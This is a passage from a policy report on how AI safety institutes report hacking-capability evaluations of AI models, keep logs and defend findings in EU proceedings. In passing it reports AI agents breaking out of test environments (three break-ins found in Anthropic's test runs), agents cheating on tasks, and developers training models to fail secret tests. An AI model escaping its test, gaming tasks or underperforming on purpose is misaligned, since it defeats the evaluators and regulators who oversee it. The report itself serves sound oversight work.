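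### One common suite or several independent ones

If every country used the same suite, scores would be directly comparable, poorer countries wouldn't have to build their own tests, and more experts would look for faults in each task. Companies would also face fewer overlapping demands. CEPA warns of a patchwork of competing national standards. But it quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute and doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world.

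The pilot is a good reason for countries to keep some variety in how they test. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original setup, they would probably all have obtained scores of about 90% and taken their agreement as confirmation. A common test suite could spread that kind of error to every country. A leak would also ruin the suite for everyone, and whoever runs it would decide which harms matter.

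Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If three countries use the same test in the same way, they may all make the same mistake, so the chance that all three miss the model can be as high as 20%. With three fully independent tests, it drops to 0.8%. In practice the drop would be smaller, because institutes share tools and ideas. Independent tests also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, and each false alarm means more work for the developer and the regulators.

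The best compromise is probably for institutes to share a core set of tasks and add independent tests of their own. The shared tasks would serve as anchor items for comparing results, and each country would add tasks for its own laws, languages and threats. Different institutes should write and run the extra tests, or they will repeat each other's mistakes. If one institute flags a model, the others should examine it more closely before anyone restricts it.

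Regulators shouldn't simply average conflicting results. In the pilot, the three institutes' initial GSM8K scores averaged 93.7%, which was lower than every institute's score after Singapore corrected an error in its own. The institutes found the error by reading each other's logs, and a regulator with two conflicting foreign reports should ask for access to the logs behind them.

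## Reporting the result and defending it when the developer objects

A year after the first test in the invented case, the same developer submits a stronger model. The institute gives it one attempt at each of 200 independent tasks, and it succeeds on 116 of them, or 58%. Under the decision rule that allows for an unclear result, a model that scores 56.5% or more is over the limit. The developer could now lose a product, so its engineers and lawyers will look for mistakes in all of the institute's work.

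### What the report should contain

A stranger should be able to follow the institute's reasoning from the law to the finding.

| Part of the report | What the institute would write in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Legal question | Can the model carry out serious cyberattacks without expert help, which the law defines as succeeding more than 50% of the time on the official tasks? |
| Construct | The ability to break into a protected company network and retrieve a hidden text without human hints |
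| Model | The exact version, the company that hosted it, whether safeguards were off, and any difference from the version that will go on sale |
| Protocol | 200 tasks with one attempt each; the tools, prompts, time limit and scoring rule; the date on which the institute registered them |
| Departures from the protocol | Six tasks got an extra hour because the simulated networks were running slowly |
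| Result | 116 successes in 200 attempts, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.2% to 64.8% |
| Limits | The networks had no active defenders; the score was still rising when the time for elicitation ran out |
| Finding | The model is over the limit, because the decision rule requires at least 56.5% and it scored 58% |

A small departure from the test protocol can change the regulator's decision. Suppose the model succeeded on four of the six tasks that got extra time. If those four counted as failures, it would have 112 successes, or 56%, and the regulator would have to order more tests. The report should therefore state who approved the extra hour, whether that person knew the score, and what the result would have been without it. The transcripts might show whether the finding stands, because it does if the agent finished even one of the four tasks within the original time.

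On 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute published advice on reporting evaluations on the website of ISED, the department that leads it. The institute asks evaluators to be as open as they safely can, to explain why they chose a metric as well as how they calculated it, and to state when and in which languages they wrote the test items. It recommends including a confidence interval in almost every report and disclosing the evaluators' ties to the developer. A public institute should also disclose any ties to the developer's rivals, since the developer will probably look for those first.

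*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a checklist that would also expose selective reporting. Evaluators would state whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and who received results at each stage. Without the first item, an institute could test four versions of a model and publish only the highest score. A timeline would show whether a minister saw the score before staff decided what to do about the slow networks.

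### Which logs to keep

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the instructions, the tools and the starting state of the network, so they can prove nobody gave the agent a hint. The execution log records each command, error and step of reasoning, and shows whether the agent solved the task or cheated. An outsider can recalculate the score from the outputs and the record of how the scorer graded them.

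According to the paper, missing context is the most common obstacle to this kind of analysis. An institute can't recover a missing command afterwards, which is a good reason to check the logs during the trial run.

A regulator should also set aside empty and incomplete runs without deleting them. Dubois and colleagues removed such runs before analysing their logs, which is reasonable in research. But if a regulator does the same, the developer may suspect that the missing runs were failures that would have lowered the score.

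The institute can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, to prove that nobody has altered the logs. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If the institute lodges the hash with a court on the day of the test, an expert can recalculate it years later and compare the two. *Evaluation Cards* suggests hashes for preregistered plans that evaluators can't publish, and they would work for secret tasks too. A matching hash shows that the tasks are the original ones, but they may still be poorly designed.

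The institute may need these records for a long time. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission normally has five years from a provider's conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or for access to a model restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count.

Good logs can also reveal problems nobody was looking for at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins it later disclosed, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

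### The EU's procedure for contesting a finding

Articles 5 to 9 of the regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, set out how the Commission must treat a provider it may fine. Under Article 5, the Commission can question the provider and test its model before formally opening proceedings.

Before that point the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach of the AI Act. A score of 58% on a hacking test wouldn't be enough by itself, because the Act sets no limit on scores. The Commission would have to connect the score to a duty, for example by showing that the provider knew of the danger and did nothing to reduce it.

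Article 5 doesn't limit how long interim measures can last, and the provider's right to see the file begins only later. A provider could therefore lose its EU sales before seeing most of the evidence, although it could ask the EU courts to suspend the order. The Commission could defend the order more easily if it handed over the test report on the same day.

If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider misled it or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. If it intends to impose a fine, it first sends the provider its preliminary findings.

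Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 calendar days to reply. That is about 15 working days, fewer than the Code of Practice's 20 for most evaluations, so a provider that wants to repeat the test will probably need an extension. It has to request one, with reasons, before the deadline. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes that only supply evidence don't count, so the provider can attach the logs of its own tests.

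Under Article 8, the provider can now see every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, but the Commission may redact confidential parts. The provider can hire a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance, who can see the file without redactions. They can't share it with anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure, so the engineers who know the model best may never see some of the evidence against it. The outside team has one week to ask for a version that the provider may read, or for more named people to be given access, and the Commission may agree only in exceptional cases.

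Even the outside team's access has exceptions. The Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would probably harm whoever submitted it and that harm outweighs the provider's need to see it. The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission, the Scientific Panel and other authorities, though the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

Article 9 lets the Commission require companies to mark and justify their business secrets. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as open. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, the company has one week to object before disclosure.

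These safeguards apply to fines. If the Commission instead restricts a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, Article 94 applies a rule from EU product law that normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond.

In the EU, no contested evaluation seems to have led to a decision or reached a court by early December 2026. Other countries are harder to be sure about. The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, but had not announced formal proceedings or imposed a penalty. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that several US states were also investigating.

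If proceedings begin, the first dispute may still be over whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's research exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx cites a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, but it also mentions experts who disagree. A ruling on that point wouldn't settle how regulators should defend a score.

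### Showing the developer secret test items

The developer in the invented case has a strong argument for seeing the 200 tasks, since any of them could be faulty. But if its engineers see them, they could train the next model to fail them, and the institute would have to write new ones. Disclosing questions about nerve agents could also spread dangerous knowledge.

Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't mention test tasks, so it is unclear how Article 8 would apply to them. If Commission staff wrote the tasks, the Commission might call them internal documents and refuse access. If a company supplied them, the Commission could weigh the harm to that company's business. The exception for documents that others submit doesn't mention harm to the public, which is the main reason to protect tasks about weapons. The Commission would be wise to let the outside experts see the tasks even if it doesn't have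 to, because a court may distrust a fine based on a test that nobody on the developer's side could examine.

ISED's post distinguishes three audiences for sensitive material. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under suitable controls, and developers may get detailed findings so they can fix weaknesses. This works well when everyone wants a safer model, but less well in a legal dispute, because the developer needs the details to defend itself and could also use them to beat the next test.

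A regulator has at least four ways to deal with this.

| Solution | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts see every item and promise secrecy | Whether the items and scoring work | The developer's engineers can't help them |
| The regulator releases a sample | Whether typical items are reasonable | The sample may miss faulty items |
| A neutral party repeats the test | Whether the institute ran it properly | The repeat has the same faults if the items are bad |
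| The regulator releases all the items and retires them | Whether the items and scoring work, with the developer's engineers taking part | A new set is expensive, and some items are too dangerous to release |

Outside experts are the best choice for most disputes, and Article 8 already provides for them. An expert who joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents. But the regulation doesn't forbid the move, and the expert will still remember the tasks. The Commission can have experts read the most dangerous items on its own premises.

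Releasing a sample of the tasks exposes less of the test set than releasing all of them, but it is weaker evidence that the score is correct. Suppose the scoring counted a failure as a success on 20 of the 200 tasks. Correcting those errors would lower the model's score from 58% to 48%, yet a random sample of 20 tasks would include none of them about 11% of the time. If the regulator picks the sample itself, the developer will also suspect it of choosing the best tasks. ISED warns that developers can use released items to generate similar training data, so an institute would have to keep back a large part of the set.

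For dangerous subjects, ISED suggests releasing synthetic examples, which are made-up items that resemble the real ones, along with an account of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset. This material can help the public understand a test, but a developer can't use it to show that a particular task in the real test is broken.

A rerun by a neutral party, perhaps another country's institute, is most useful when the two sides disagree about something that happened during the test, such as whether the simulated networks were too slow. Both sides should agree beforehand how large a difference in scores would overturn the finding, since even two faultless runs will rarely give the same score.

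Retiring the tasks after a dispute allows the developer's own engineers to examine them. ISED's post doesn't discuss retirement, but this option suits a case in which many people have already seen the tasks. The institute in the invented case could let outside experts inspect all 200 tasks, order a rerun if they found a problem with how it ran the test, and replace the set once the case was over. It would have to budget for new tasks before the first dispute. Otherwise, it might resist disclosure simply because it couldn't pay to replace the old ones.

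### Five objections and the records that answer them

| The developer's objection | Record that answers it | When the objection should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The test measured the wrong construct | The written chain of reasoning from the law to the tasks, with the evidence for each step | Success on the tasks says little about real attacks |
| The institute tested the wrong version | The developer's signed statement of the version it supplied, and the version in each log | The version on sale differs in a way that could change the score |
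| The settings were unfair | The protocol, and the record of what staff tried during elicitation | The institute used methods that the attackers in the law wouldn't have |
| The grader made mistakes | The scorer's code and checks, or the human labels for an LLM judge | Correcting the mistakes changes the finding |
| The score is within the margin of error | The decision rule and its date, the result for each task, and the calculation | The institute ignored a source of uncertainty that would change the finding |

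The objection about the construct is the hardest to answer from records alone. In the invented case, the institute can produce the police files and expert advice that led it to choose network break-ins, but another expert could read the same evidence differently. The institute can defend its choice better if it asks an outside critic to challenge that choice before the test and keeps a record of the exchange. It could also invite the developer to comment on the construct at that stage, without revealing the tasks, which would make a later objection less convincing.

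Disputes over which version was tested should be easier to prevent. An institute testing through an API can't see which model is answering, so it should get the developer to confirm the version in writing at the start and end of testing. It could also send the same harmless prompts every day, because a sudden change in the answers would suggest that somebody had replaced or updated the model. If the developer changes the model after the test, it can ask for a new test, but the first finding still stands for the old version.

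A developer may call the settings unfair because the institute tuned the prompts more for the developer's model than for a rival's. But the legal question in the invented case is whether a criminal without expert help could have used the same setup. The elicitation record should show how long staff worked, how much each change added to the score and whether staff stayed within the protocol's cap.

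For the hacking tasks, the scorer only has to recognise the hidden text, so the institute can answer most complaints by showing that the scorer accepted the stored solution and rejected a wrong answer on every task. The institute needs much more evidence to defend grades from an LLM judge. Dubois and colleagues note that such judges can prefer longer answers, or answers from models similar to themselves, so a developer could plausibly claim that the judge favoured a competitor. They recommend having the judge cite the passage behind each grade, and revalidating the whole setup whenever the judge changes.

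The developer's strongest objection may be to the margin of error. The interval in the report, 51.2% to 64.8%, is entirely above the limit, but it assumes that the tasks are independent. If the developer's outside experts found that groups of five tasks shared a network, with the same correlation as in the earlier example, the interval would widen to about 48% to 68%. The model would no longer be clearly over the limit, and the regulator would have to withdraw the finding and order more tests. The institute should record which tasks share a network and adjust the interval itself before it sends the report.
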